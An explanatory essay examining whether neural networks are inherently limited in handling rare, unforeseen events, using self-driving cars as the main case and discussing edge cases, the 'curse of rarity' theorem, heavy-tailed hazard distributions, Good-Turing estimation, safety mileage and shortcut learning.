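# Are neural networks inherently limited in handling rare, unforeseen events?

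## The claim and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules a programmer wrote. Neural networks recognise speech, translate text and detect pedestrians for driverless taxis. Critics have argued for years that nobody should trust them with open-ended work such as driving, because they will keep meeting events that were not in their examples. Defenders answer that more examples, simulation or a person on call will deal with most of those events, and that dealing with most of them is enough.

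Phil Koopman gives a good example of such an event in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, was driving towards a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. He could have driven between them, but the scene felt risky, so he slowed down. Then he noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he could not see. If he had kept going, he would have snagged the leash and dragged the dog, and possibly the owner, down the road. The dog's posture, which ordinarily has almost no bearing on where to steer, was the clue that decided whether to drive or stop.

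### Networks, training and the training distribution

The basic part of a network is a small piece of arithmetic, which has hardly changed since 1960, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). A unit takes in some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a threshold b, and passes the sum through a function s that typically squashes it into a fixed range:

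output = s(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. The first layer might take in the brightness values of a camera image, and the last might output a score for "pedestrian" or a steering angle. The whole network is therefore a function from inputs to outputs, and its weights (hundreds of billions of them in the largest language models) determine which function it is.

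The weights usually start as random numbers. Training presents an example, compares the network's output with the right answer, and expresses the difference as a single number, the error L. A procedure called back-propagation then works out, for every weight, how much L would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent uses the result to move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

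new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the size of the step. Repeating these steps over millions of examples reduces the average error. A situation that occurs only twice in the data barely changes the weights compared with one that makes up half of it. The procedure does not measure the error on situations outside the data.

The training distribution is the range of situations, with their frequencies, from which the training examples came. Koopman gives the example of a car whose data come from dry days and wet days. A frozen road is out of distribution, meaning that this way of collecting data would almost never produce it. A damp road with no puddles may be too, although it lies between dry and wet. Sand or spilled oil on a dry road is a trickier case, because it belongs to the dry days that the data are meant to represent but is so rare that no example turned up.

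A toy experiment clearly shows how a network can fail outside its training data. In *Deep Learning*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) describes a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy a number, so that an input of 12 should produce an output of 12. The numbers were in binary, and he trained the networks only on even ones. The networks learned to copy these, along with some even numbers that were not in the training data, but they failed on every odd number, giving 14 for 15, for instance. Adding units and layers did not help.

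Gradient descent explains the result. Every even number ends in a binary 0, so the input for the last digit was 0 in every training example. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input that passes through it, so the weights leading from that digit kept their random starting values. The correct last output digit was also always 0, so training pushed that output towards 0 regardless of the input. Given 15, which is 1111 in binary, the network copies the first three digits and outputs 0 for the last, which gives 1110, or 14.

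"Copy the number" and "copy the number but end it in 0" give the same answer for every even number in binary, so nothing in the data favoured the rule Marcus had in mind. People choose that rule anyway, but a three-layer network from 1997 cannot show whether a large network trained on varied data would too.

### The argument in four steps

Marcus's toy has the shape, in miniature, of a general argument against using networks in the open world:

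1. Real tasks have very many relevant variables, and some that never mattered before start to matter without warning.
2. Training yields a solution that depends on only a few of those variables.
3. When an event turns on the other variables, nothing that the network has learned governs its output.
4. No amount of data, no increase in size and no change of design removes this fault.

The four-step form is a reconstruction from the work of several critics. No canonical text seems to assemble the steps this way, and some of the critics who supply the early steps do not accept the conclusion.

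The second step describes what is called a low-dimensional solution. An image of a thousand by a thousand pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of three million numbers, and each independent way that list can vary is a dimension. A rule is low-dimensional if its output depends on only a few of these dimensions. Those few often include a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what makes it right. Koopman's team came across an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones, and by Koopman's account, a system trained on fair-weather data can learn to associate yellow with road signs.

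The claim about endless variables has the widest support. In *AI and the ludic fallacy*, an early prediction that self-driving cars would burst the AI boom, Filip Piekniewski (2016) wrote that "literally anything can happen in the middle of the road". *Autonomous driving where driverless cars still have some catching up to do*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, says more soberly that however many situations the developers have thought of, others can still overwhelm the vehicle. *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a discussion of Marcus's paper, makes the bluntest statement about what happens in those situations. It says networks achieve impressive results between known examples, but calls their failure at extrapolation (producing outputs for inputs outside the region that the data cover) "absolute".

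A later thread by Piekniewski, reproduced in New Savanna's *Some statistical problems with AI* (2022), comes closest to stating the whole argument in one place. He assumes that unusual driving situations have a heavy tail, meaning that very many kinds of event are each very rare but together too frequent to ignore. He argues that this, combined with the enormous number of dimensions in an image, makes the next unusual situation almost certain to be unlike all those already collected, "independent of the size of the sample". Teaching a network from a collection of them therefore "is doomed to fail", in his view.

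Piekniewski qualifies this conclusion later in the thread. He says that unusual situations may all differ but still come from common mechanisms, and that a system that grasped those mechanisms might be able to handle the situations. He also thinks networks that learn to predict the next state of the world are probably the right direction. So his argument is against one way of training a network, and it rests on what he acknowledges is an assumption about the tail.

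The conclusion combines separate claims about data, size and design, and critics disagree about them. Ben Dickson argues in *Why deep learning won't give us level 5 self-driving cars* (TechTalks, 2020) that no amount of data would make a deep learning system trustworthy on the road, because it will always meet some new situation it can't handle. But he calls several redesigns promising, including hybrids of networks and explicit symbols and one approach that uses only networks. Ruling out every design as well takes a different, mathematical kind of argument, like the one Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have put forward.

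### Which events count

Discussions of driverless cars usually use the term "edge case" for an unusual situation that a system was not prepared for. Koopman defines an edge case as anything the training data under-represent, even if people find it ordinary, such as an ice cream truck in winter. He adds that, equipment faults aside, any mistake by the car shows by definition that it has met an edge case. This is sensible engineering practice, because it stops developers from excusing a failure as a freak event. But the definition can't be used to test the four-step argument, because if every failure counts as an edge case, the claim that "networks fail at edge cases" can never be false. A test needs a description of the events that does not depend on how the car performed.

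Some events are known about in advance but are so rare that the data contain few or no examples of them. Koopman compares this to learning about the Powerball lottery from a million tickets. The grand prize is well known, but the odds of winning it are 1 in 292,201,338, so the chance that the data include a grand-prize winner is about a third of one percent.

Other events are unforeseen but built from familiar parts. The leash is one example, since people, dogs and cables are all common. Koopman gives another by comparing two stop signs. In one scene, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary sign, and the car should stop, let the person cross, and go. In the other, a construction worker is holding the pole, and the car should stay put until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any good data set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but the right action here depends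 on whether the pole is fixed in the ground. Porsche's *Identifying corner cases* describes a flat-bed truck carrying a car that faces backwards, which the camera system of the vehicle behind interprets as oncoming traffic.

Events of this sort are numerous because familiar elements can combine in so many ways. A thousand elements make about half a million pairs and 166 million triples. Almost none of these combinations affect how to drive, but no engineer can check them all to find the ones that do.

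Some events contain something new to everyone, so nobody could have foreseen them. No network, human driver or hand-written program can be specifically prepared for these events, so failing at them counts against networks in particular only if something else does better. Koopman thinks that people do better because they notice that something is strange and reduce their exposure while they work out what it is. They can do this without knowing anything else about the event.

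Events can move from one group to another over time. Now that Koopman has told the story of the leash, any company can stage it on a test track or in a simulator, so an event that was unforeseen is now merely rare. But there will never be a complete list of the events a system could meet.

### How strong a claim the critics make

"Limited" is as ambiguous as "edge case". It may mean that networks can learn to deal with rare, unforeseen events, but only with a great deal of data and time. In *Limits of Deep Learning*, François Chollet sees "no hard limitations" on what a network can learn from dense enough examples, though he thinks it unrealistic to collect them for driving as a whole. "Limited" may also mean that engineers have not solved the problem yet, which will stop being true if somebody succeeds. Or it may mean that the problem is impossible in principle, for any network with any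 training. Only this last claim makes the limit inherent, and failures on the road, however many, cannot establish it by themselves.

In his August 2023 essay *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*, Marcus claims that more complicated domains have more unanticipated outliers, and that nobody has yet worked out how to build a car that can deal with them. He repeats an example from a 2016 interview. A driver who has seen few parades can still reason that there are a lot of people about and that it would be best to stop and wait. A car that relies on resemblance to its training data may do the same, or the crowd may confuse it because it doesn't match the system's data on individual people. Safety then depends on what the training data happened to contain. Marcus does not claim that a solution is mathematically impossible. In his 2018 paper, he writes that there is nothing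 wrong with the mathematics of deep learning and that, with infinite data and computing power, there might be little need for any other technique. But data are never infinite, and he wants other methods used alongside neural networks.

*Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* (2017) draws on Brooks's own neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts. When a stopped vehicle blocks a narrow one-way street there, Brooks asks whether the car behind should sound its horn. A gentle toot will move a driver who is texting, but it is useless against a delivery truck and cruel to somebody who is helping a frail person out of a car. One morning, construction closed the only legal exit from his street, and he had to drive the wrong way down a one-way road to get out. Hardly any of this is rare, and none of it is unforeseeable. These situations are difficult because a competent driver draws so many distinctions,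 and Brooks expects other neighbourhoods to have their own sets.

He suspected that the cars would need to be as intelligent as people to handle every case well, and he expected the work on technology, law and infrastructure to take decades. But when a reader challenged him, he answered that "it will all get solved". That places him among those who think the limit can be overcome, but only with a lot of work.

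The reader was Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, and his comments under the essay summarise the defence. He argues that fleets will gather thousands of human lifetimes of driving experience. Engineers put each strange thing a car meets into a simulator, generate a thousand variants of it, and test every new version of the software against them all. When a car still gets stuck, a person in a control centre looks through its cameras and tells it what to do. In his account, the number of troublesome situations never falls to zero, but it does not have to, because "humans fail at strange road situations all the time, and we deploy them."

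Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has defended neural networks on other grounds. In 2020 remarks quoted by Dickson, he said he saw "no fundamental challenges remaining" to building a car that can drive itself anywhere, only a long tail of small problems. He relied on data from the road and had little faith in simulators, because any simulation covers only part of the real world's complexity. The defenders disagree about which remedy will work, and the critics about how serious the fault is.

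Both sides also have to decide what counts as coping. Templeton treats the person in the control centre as part of the solution. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) agrees to count Waymo's driverless taxis when scoring one of his old forecasts, but calls them a "watered down" version of what he meant because remote staff can step in. Koopman accepts remote assistants as necessary but worries that the car may not recognise when it needs help, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in situations where it has had too little training.

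## Why rare events are hard to learn from data

Training averages over all its examples, so rare events barely change a network's weights. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, engineers who work on testing driverless cars, set out to measure how much harm this does. They complained that people in their field kept invoking a "long-tail challenge" that nobody had defined, and they responded with a theorem about gradients. A revised version of the paper appeared in a journal as *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024). *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) opens by citing the idea as an illustration of a major obstacle to fully autonomous driving.

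### Rarity and dimensionality

The name plays on the "curse of dimensionality", a phrase Richard Bellman coined in his work on dynamic programming. Suppose a function of d variables never changes faster than some fixed rate. Finding its value everywhere to within an error ε by measuring it on a grid takes on the order of (1/ε)^d points. With ε = 0.1, two variables need about a hundred points and ten variables need about ten billion. Camera images have vastly more variables, so no data set could fill the grid.

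Liu and Feng think deep learning has made much progress on this problem. Networks play Go at a superhuman level, even though Liu and Feng put the game's number of possible states at 10³⁶⁰. One technique they credit forces the input through a narrow middle layer, so that a few numbers must represent thousands. On their account, dependence on a few directions of variation is part of the reason neural networks can handle large inputs at all, though critics treat it as the fault in these networks.

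Rarity is a separate problem. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025), by He, Fan and colleagues including Liu and Feng, sorts problems by how complex the environment is and how rare the events of interest are. Chess is a simple environment in which those events are common. Predicting a protein's shape involves far more variables, but deep learning has worked. Dangerous events on an offshore platform are rare, but the system is simple enough for engineers to calculate their probability.

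Driving safety involves both rare events and many variables, and each makes the other harder to handle. Statisticians usually study rare events by sampling them more often than they occur and then correcting for the excess, but the variance of the resulting estimates can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Deep learning is usually used to handle many variables, but rare events provide too few examples for it.

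### The theorem

Take a single weight in the network, and let Y be the gradient that one example contributes for it, which amounts to how hard that example pulls on the weight and in which direction. Training needs the average pull μ over all situations, and it estimates this from n examples:

μ̃ = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ

Now divide all events into a small critical set B, with total probability ρ, and an ordinary set A that contains everything else. Liu and Feng suppose that ordinary events carry no useful signal, in the sense that their pulls average out to zero. Somebody who could recognise the critical events could then ignore all the others:

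μ̂ = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ · 1_B(Xᵢ)

The factor 1_B(Xᵢ) equals 1 if example i is critical and 0 if it isn't. Both formulas give the right answer on average, but they differ in how widely individual estimates scatter around it:

Var(μ̃) ≥ (1/ρ) · Var(μ̂)

The proof also assumes that the squared size of a pull is independent of whether the event is critical, so E[Y²·1_B] = ρ·E[Y²]. The variance per example of the filtered estimate is then ρE[Y²] − μ². Since ρ is at most 1, this is at most ρ(E[Y²] − μ²), which is ρ times the variance per example of the unfiltered estimate.

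For critical events, Liu and Feng suggest a value of ρ = 10⁻⁶, which makes the variance of the unfiltered estimate at least a million times that of the filtered one. At that rate, about a thousand of every billion examples are critical. If those thousand all pull equally hard in the same direction, the filtered estimate will typically be off by about 3 percent. The unfiltered estimate also includes the other 999,999,000 examples, which pull just as hard but in random directions. Their pulls don't cancel exactly, and the remainder is typically about 32 times as large as the combined pull of the critical examples. Bringing the unfiltered error down to 3 percent would take a million times as many examples.

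The journal version gives the factor as 10ʳ, where r = −log₁₀ ρ is the "rarity" of the critical events, and describes the variance as growing exponentially with rarity. This is the same result as in 2022, though it sounds worse. Because r is a logarithm, an event that is ten times rarer increases r by one and multiplies the factor by ten.

How well the figure of a million applies to real training depends on the two conditions. Liu and Feng say that neither is strictly required in practice, and that the independence assumption should hold roughly at the start of training, when the weights are still random. But a network learning to recognise objects has the most to learn from ordinary examples at the start, so their pulls do not average out to zero. They do later, largely because the network now gets ordinary examples right, and right answers produce small pulls. If ordinary pulls have shrunk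 to a hundredth of the size of critical ones, the penalty at ρ = 10⁻⁶ is about a hundred.

The conditions fit Liu and Feng's example task much better. In that task, a network learns to steer the surrounding traffic to challenge the car under test, and uneventful driving contains almost no information about how to do that at any stage. A penalty of a million is therefore better read as specific to one kind of task than as a constant of deep learning, though even a penalty of a hundred is serious.

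Other difficulties do not depend on the theorem. Liu and Feng report that in safety-critical perception the common cases often outnumber the rare ones by more than a million to one, but existing methods for rebalancing data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. The dangerous event is often a run of errors, which is much rarer than a single error. Misreading an object in one video frame may do no harm, but misreading it in several frames in a row can cause a crash. The problem also gets worse as the car gets safer, because it produces fewer critical events to learn from.

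Filtering is also harder than it looks. Liu and Feng point out that crashes alone are not enough, because training also requires near misses in which the car did the right thing. Much of a crash recording may also be uneventful until somebody swerves.

### Two worlds with the same number of surprises

An event that never appears in the data contributes nothing to either formula, so the theorem applies only to critical events already in the data, while Koopman's argument is about those that are missing. Liu and Feng write that whether the distribution has a long tail is "not essential", but it matters a great deal to Koopman. The two positions are compatible because the theorem depends only on the total probability of critical events, and Koopman asks how many kinds of event share that probability.

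He made the argument with two imaginary worlds in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop. The version below uses more extreme numbers than his. In both worlds, a car meets one dangerous surprise per 100,000 miles. The first world has 100 types of hazard and the second has 10 million, and within each world all types are equally common. The developers drive 100 million miles, so they meet about 1,000 surprises, and they fix each type of hazard perfectly the first time they see it.

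| | 100 hazard types | 10 million hazard types |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between encounters with any one type | 10 million | 1 trillion |
| Average sightings of each type in 100 million miles | 10 | 0.0001 |
| Share of types still unseen | 0.0045% | 99.99% |
| Miles between surprises after all the fixes | 2.2 billion | 100,010 |

The unseen shares come from a standard formula. If a type turns up k times on average, the chance that it has not turned up is about e⁻ᵏ, which gives e⁻¹⁰ for the first world and e⁻⁰·⁰⁰⁰¹ for the second. The programme of driving and fixing has worked very well in the first world. In the second, the developers have done the same amount of driving and made far more fixes, but the car goes only ten miles further between surprises than when they started.

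Koopman gives an example with 100,000 types of hazard, each of which turns up once in 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing would uncover about 1 percent of them, and fixing those would raise the average distance between surprises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he concluded that a heavy tail of rare hazards could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving, finding failures and fixing them. The car would also need to detect surprises and stay safe while facing them.

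The real world resembles neither of these, because some hazards are common and others extremely rare. Fixing the common ones brings quick gains, but progress then slows. How much it slows depends on the tail of the distribution. Koopman left open whether that tail is heavy, and his slide on the subject is titled "The Real World: Heavy Tail Distribution(?)".

One reason to expect a heavy tail is the number of ways that parts of a system can interact. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a hypothetical self-driving car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a new problem. That gives about 1.2 billion possible groups of six. Even if only one group in a thousand ever causes trouble, there are more than a million types of failure. However, counting combinations does not establish how often such failures occur on a road.

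The argument also assumes that each fix works only for the type of hazard that prompted it. If each fix also covered a thousand related types, 10 million types would behave like 10,000, and 100 million miles of driving would remove nearly 10% of the surprises instead of 0.01%. Piekniewski concedes that unusual situations may come from common mechanisms, in which case one fix could cover many of them. The effective number of hazard types therefore depends on how well the learner generalizes as well as on the world.

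### Estimating what remains unseen

Developers who have met a thousand surprises would like to know which kind of world they are in. Statisticians know this as the problem of the missing mass. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes it with an urn: after drawing some coloured balls, what is the probability that the next ball will have a new colour? Alan Turing faced a version of the problem while breaking the Enigma cipher, according to *The Voice of Optimization* (2018), because he wanted to check only some of the possible words and still be confident that few new ones would turn up. The statistician I. J. Good published the solution in 1953:

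probability that the next event is of a new type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of events seen)

This works because the events that would have been new had they come last are exactly those whose type appears once in the log. Their share of the log therefore estimates how often the next event will be new. *Forking* (2026) gives the exact form. The expected number of types seen once in n + 1 events, divided by n + 1, equals the expected probability of meeting a new type after n events.

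In the world with 100 hazard types, a log of 1,000 surprises will almost certainly contain no type that appears only once, so the estimate is zero. The true value is 0.0045 percent. In the world with 10 million types, there is about a 95 percent chance that all 1,000 surprises are of different types. If they are, the estimate is 1,000/1,000, or 100 percent, and the true value is 99.99 percent.

The difference shows up after only 10 million miles and 100 surprises. By then, the developers in the first world would have about 37 types that appear once in their log, which gives an estimate of 37 percent, while those in the second would almost certainly still have an estimate at or near 100 percent. Finding out that the tail is heavy therefore takes far less driving than dealing with it.

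The formula is attractive here because it needs no assumption about how many types there are or how common each one is. *Strong Consistency of the Good-Turing Estimator* proves that, under natural conditions, it converges to the right answer as the data grow. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) reports that it is erratic for small samples. *Forking* tested a version of it on language data, predicting how often a familiar context would be followed by something new. The predictions closely tracked the real pattern across contexts of different frequency but were roughly 6 to 14 percent too low, an error that would make a car look safer than it is.

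Seeing a hazard once may also not be enough to learn it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to estimate the probability of situations that have too few examples in the data, rather than none. Even in the easy world, where the developers have seen practically all 100 types after 100 million miles, this probability can be large. If their network needs ten examples of a type to learn it, nearly half of the surprises it meets will still be of types it has not learned.

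The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the types and their frequencies stay fixed. Harel and his co-authors (2020) argue that they never will, because people keep inventing things and companies keep putting systems into new places. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of electric scooters. Many data sets for detecting road users contain no scooters, so a network trained on them would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. A log recorded before scooters arrived could contain no types seen only once and still give no warning of scooters.

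Koopman proposes using the rate of new surprises as a safety measure in *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020). Software engineers have done something similar for more than forty years, plotting how many bugs they find in each week of testing and fitting a curve to estimate how many more they would find if they continued. For cars, he would count only surprises that expose a gap in what the designers thought the car had to handle. Disengagements, in which the safety driver takes over or the system gives up, can reveal such surprises, but many of them come from ordinary software mistakes. He also insists that someone actively look for surprises, because the rate will also fall if a team dismisses harmless oddities.

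In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied a related calculation to highD, a public set of highway recordings. They trained a network to sort traffic scenarios into a catalogue of categories, then treated each category as a coupon in the coupon collector's problem, the problem of finding how many random draws it takes to get at least one coupon of every type. Because real categories differ in frequency, they used simulation to find the answer. They also added an imaginary category, representing one the recordings had missed, to work out how much data would have revealed it.

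The two imaginary worlds show how much the result depends on the length of the catalogue. A 95 percent chance of meeting every type at least once requires about 76 million miles of driving in the first world and about 19 trillion in the second.

For highways, Roßberg and colleagues chose the size of the catalogue themselves, and they discuss the trade-off between how well the categories fit and how much data it takes to call the set complete. They also chose how rare the imaginary category should be, so "complete" means that nothing more common than that category is likely to be missing. The scenarios consist of the positions and speeds of vehicles, so the method could certify a data set as complete even if it contained no record of a dog or a leash. They also review an alternative from de Gelder and colleagues, which describes scenarios with tags chosen by experts, but object that it cannot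 detect anything outside those tags.

### How many miles it takes to demonstrate safety

A company could measure how often its cars crash instead of counting hazards. It would then not have to decide what counts as a type of hazard, but crashes are rare. Liu and Feng cite Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock's *Driving to safety* (2016) for the figure that a car as safe as a human driver would be involved in one fatality per 100 million miles on average. Citing the same paper, they say that validating safety at the human level would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

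A fleet would have to drive at least about 300 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that it is as safe as human drivers or safer. If its true fatality rate were the human rate of about one per 100 million miles, the probability of driving m miles without a fatality would be e^(−m/100,000,000), which falls below 5 percent at about 300 million miles.

Showing that the car is safer by a definite margin takes much longer, because the company must measure the rate of deaths, not just observe that none occurred. By a simple calculation, proving that a car is safer at all takes nearly 8 billion miles of driving if it is really 20 percent safer. If it is 5 percent safer, the proof takes roughly 150 billion miles, during which the car would kill about 1,400 people.

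In a NASA talk, Koopman uses a rule of thumb to reach a figure in the same range. If critical mishaps occur once per 100 million miles, he would test for three to ten times that distance. He settles on a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

These estimates concern deaths. Crashes with injuries or damage are far more frequent, so statistics on them build up sooner, and real fleets have begun to supply them. The required mileage is the same for any type of driver, including a car that runs entirely on hand-written rules.

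He and colleagues argue that developers should aim to prove that a car's overall probability of failure is below an agreed threshold, and stop trying to prove it safe in every possible scenario. Aviation already uses such thresholds, such as one failure in a billion flight hours. On this view, many unseen hazards are tolerable if their combined probability is small enough. The second imaginary world is alarming because its 10 million hazards together produce a surprise every 100,000 miles. If they produced one every 100 billion miles, hardly anybody would care that the developers had not seen them. Templeton's defence of driverless cars, that the number of troublesome situations need not reach zero, also depends on their combined probability being small enough.

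### Which learners pay the price

Of these calculations, only the gradient theorem refers to neural networks. The two-worlds argument would apply equally to a team of programmers who wrote a new rule after every surprise. Abrecht and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Bosch similarly say that risks from unknown influences affect any automated driving system. The industry's safety standard, ISO 21448, accordingly calls for every manufacturer to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptably low and to keep monitoring its cars after release.

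The calculations also don't show that any event is permanently impossible to learn. Any type of hazard with a fixed chance of occurring will turn up if the fleet drives for long enough. The calculations show that a learner can need an absurdly large amount of data if it finds out about each hazard only by encountering it at its natural frequency. The critics therefore need other support for the fourth step of their argument, that no amount of data and no change of design will help.

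People learn to drive with little data on crashes. Liu and Feng observe that a learner typically trains for less than a hundred hours, and hardly any of those hours can include a serious crash. They see three ways to help machines deal with rare events: train them mainly on such events, which developers can collect or simulate; have them reason about rare events from ordinary ones; or make dangerous situations less common, for example with sensors built into the road.

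Reasoning from ordinary events would help most with a heavy tail of rare hazards, because it lets a learner treat many of them as the same hazard. A driver who realises that a dog on its hind legs must be straining against something will also slow down for a dog tied to a gate or a goat on a rope, without having seen either. A learner that had stored only the look of one dog and one cable would have to learn those as two more separate cases among millions. Whether a trained network is closer to the driver or to this second learner depends on which features of the scene it uses.

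## Whether trained networks learn low-dimensional solutions

The second step of the critics' argument is that training yields a solution that depends on only a few of the variables that matter. Researchers use the term "low-dimensional" for at least four properties, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one of them for evidence for another:

- The data lie near a thin surface inside the space of all possible inputs.
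- The function that the network computes changes along only a few directions of its input.
- The network's inner layers squeeze the input into a few numbers.
- Training could have succeeded by adjusting far fewer numbers than the network has weights.

### A model with two variables

Suppose the right speed for a car follows the rule y = x₁ − 5x₂, where x₁ measures how clear the road is and x₂ is 1 if there is a cable across it and 0 if there isn't. A model with two weights predicts ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If the error is L = ½(ŷ − y)², gradient descent uses these two quantities to adjust the weights:

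∂L/∂w₁ = (ŷ − y) · x₁

∂L/∂w₂ = (ŷ − y) · x₂

Now suppose nobody drove past a cable while collecting the data, so x₂ is 0 in every example. The gradient for w₂ is then always zero, however wrong the prediction is. If the weights start at 0.3 and 0.2, training moves w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0.2. The model now fits its data perfectly, but given x₁ = 3 and a cable, it outputs 3.2 when the right answer is −2. More examples without cables would not change that. The network in Marcus's copying experiment failed to copy the last binary digit for the same reason.

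The model still responds to cables, with a weight that came from a random number generator. Many engineers add a penalty that steadily shrinks all weights, which would make w₂ shrink to 0. The model would then ignore the cable and output about 3, which is still badly wrong.

The result changes if cables are rare instead of absent. Suppose x₂ equals 1 in a share p of the examples, and x₁ varies independently around zero with a variance of 1. The average step for w₂ is −ηp(w₂ + 5), so w₂ now moves towards −5, but at p times the speed at which w₁ approaches 1. If p is one in a million, w₂ takes a million times as many steps as w₁. But a single example with a cable is enough in principle to determine w₂, because this model has to respond to every cable in the same way. A large network doesn't have to, so it can fit one cable without learning anything about others.

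### How thin image data are

Almost every possible list of pixel values looks like static. Images that look like photographs seem to lie near a thin, curved region called the data manifold. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe a position on it. For example, when a camera pans across a wall, every pixel changes, but the camera's angle alone identifies each picture. That set of pictures has an intrinsic dimension of one, although it bends through thousands of pixel directions.

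The standard measurements come from Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. Their method relies on the fact that in a space of many dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours are all at nearly the same distance. If T₁ and T₂ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest images, the simplest version of the estimate is:

dimension ≈ 1 / ln(T₂/T₁)

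If a data point's second-nearest neighbour is twice as far away as its nearest, the estimate is about 1.4 dimensions, and if it is only 5 percent farther away, the estimate is about 20. Pope and colleagues used between 3 and 20 neighbours and averaged over many images. They estimated that ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 26 to 43 dimensions, although each image has 150,528 pixel values. Their estimate for the MNIST collection of handwritten digits was 7 to 13.

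They checked the method on pictures of dogs from an image generator with only ten free inputs, and its estimates of intrinsic dimension settled near ten. They also trained networks to tell two breeds apart. The networks needed more examples as the intrinsic dimension of the pictures rose from 16 to 128, but enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side barely changed the number needed.

Later work casts doubt on the exact figures. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to images of the handwritten digit 1 and got estimates from 7.9 to 84.7. It also applied them to 698 pictures of a sculpted face in which only the lighting and two coordinates of the camera vary. The answer should be 3, but the estimates ranged from 3.5 to 25.7. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) used another method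 and found 97 dimensions for MNIST at its usual size, but about 30 after shrinking the images to 12 by 12 pixels. The digits are still readable at that size, so much of what that method counts is probably fine detail. All these estimates are far below the number of pixels, but they are too imprecise to support an argument that depends on the difference between 20 and 40.

Even 26 dimensions are far too many to cover, since the grid in Bellman's curse of dimensionality would still need about 10²⁶ points.

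The estimates also describe only the collected images. A variable that changes in one photograph out of a million has almost no effect on an average over neighbours, so ImageNet could have 40 dimensions even if thousands of other variables occasionally matter in the world. The low estimates therefore make it plausible that a variable like x₂ stays at zero throughout training, but they do not measure what a network does with the variation in its training data.

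### Which directions the network uses

Theorists have a precise version of a rule that uses few directions. In a multi-index model, as *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) defines it, the output depends on the input x only through a linear transformation of it:

f(x) = g(Wx)

If x has d entries, W can combine them into k numbers, where k is much smaller than d, and g turns those k numbers into the answer. Changing x in any direction that W sends to zero doesn't affect the output. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) treats this setup as a formal version of the common belief that deep learning succeeds because it finds low-dimensional representations. An earlier proof that networks can find the right directions needed a number of examples that grew with d². *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025)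 reduces that number to near the minimum that any method needs.

These theorems do not support the critics, because they assume the opposite situation. In *Phase Transitions*, the inputs vary in every direction but the correct output depends on only a few of those directions, so a network that finds those few has found the right answer. The critics worry about cases where the correct output depends on many variables but only a few of them vary in the data.

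Simplicity bias is better evidence for the critics. It is gradient descent's tendency to settle on a simple rule when several fit the data. Simple rules usually correspond to larger regions of weight settings, so training is more likely to reach them. This bias is often why networks work on new data at all, but it does harm when the simple rule is a shortcut.

Gradient descent can make a model rely almost entirely on one of two redundant inputs. Suppose the right answer is y = x₁, but the data also contain a reading, x₃, that always equals 10x₁. A linear model fits perfectly with any weights that satisfy w₁ + 10w₃ = 1. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent ends at w₁ = 1/101 and w₃ = 10/101, because the gradient for w₃ is always ten times as large. About 99 percent of the output then comes through x₃. If x₃ later drops to zero, the model outputs about 1 percent of the right answer.

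Harshay Shah and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case with images in 2020. They placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks, and trained networks to tell the two kinds of pair apart. When they shuffled the digits, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. The networks had learned nothing usable about cars and trucks because the digits were easier to distinguish.

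In *Deep learning and shallow data*, Piekniewski illustrates the same problem by imagining a computer vision class. No student can get past 65 percent accuracy at telling cats from dogs until a newcomer hands in unreadable code that gets 95 percent. The teacher takes the code apart and finds that it looks for dog tags. If it finds one, it checks whether the bottom of the picture is brown; otherwise, it compares how yellow the two sides are. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a cat can make the code label it a dog.

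Piekniewski's conclusion is more about data than networks. He calls visual data "shallow" because most of the statistical ways to separate labelled images have nothing to do with what the labels mean. He accepts that networks could use the right features and that more data can remove any particular bias, but he expects networks to find finer biases that combine others.

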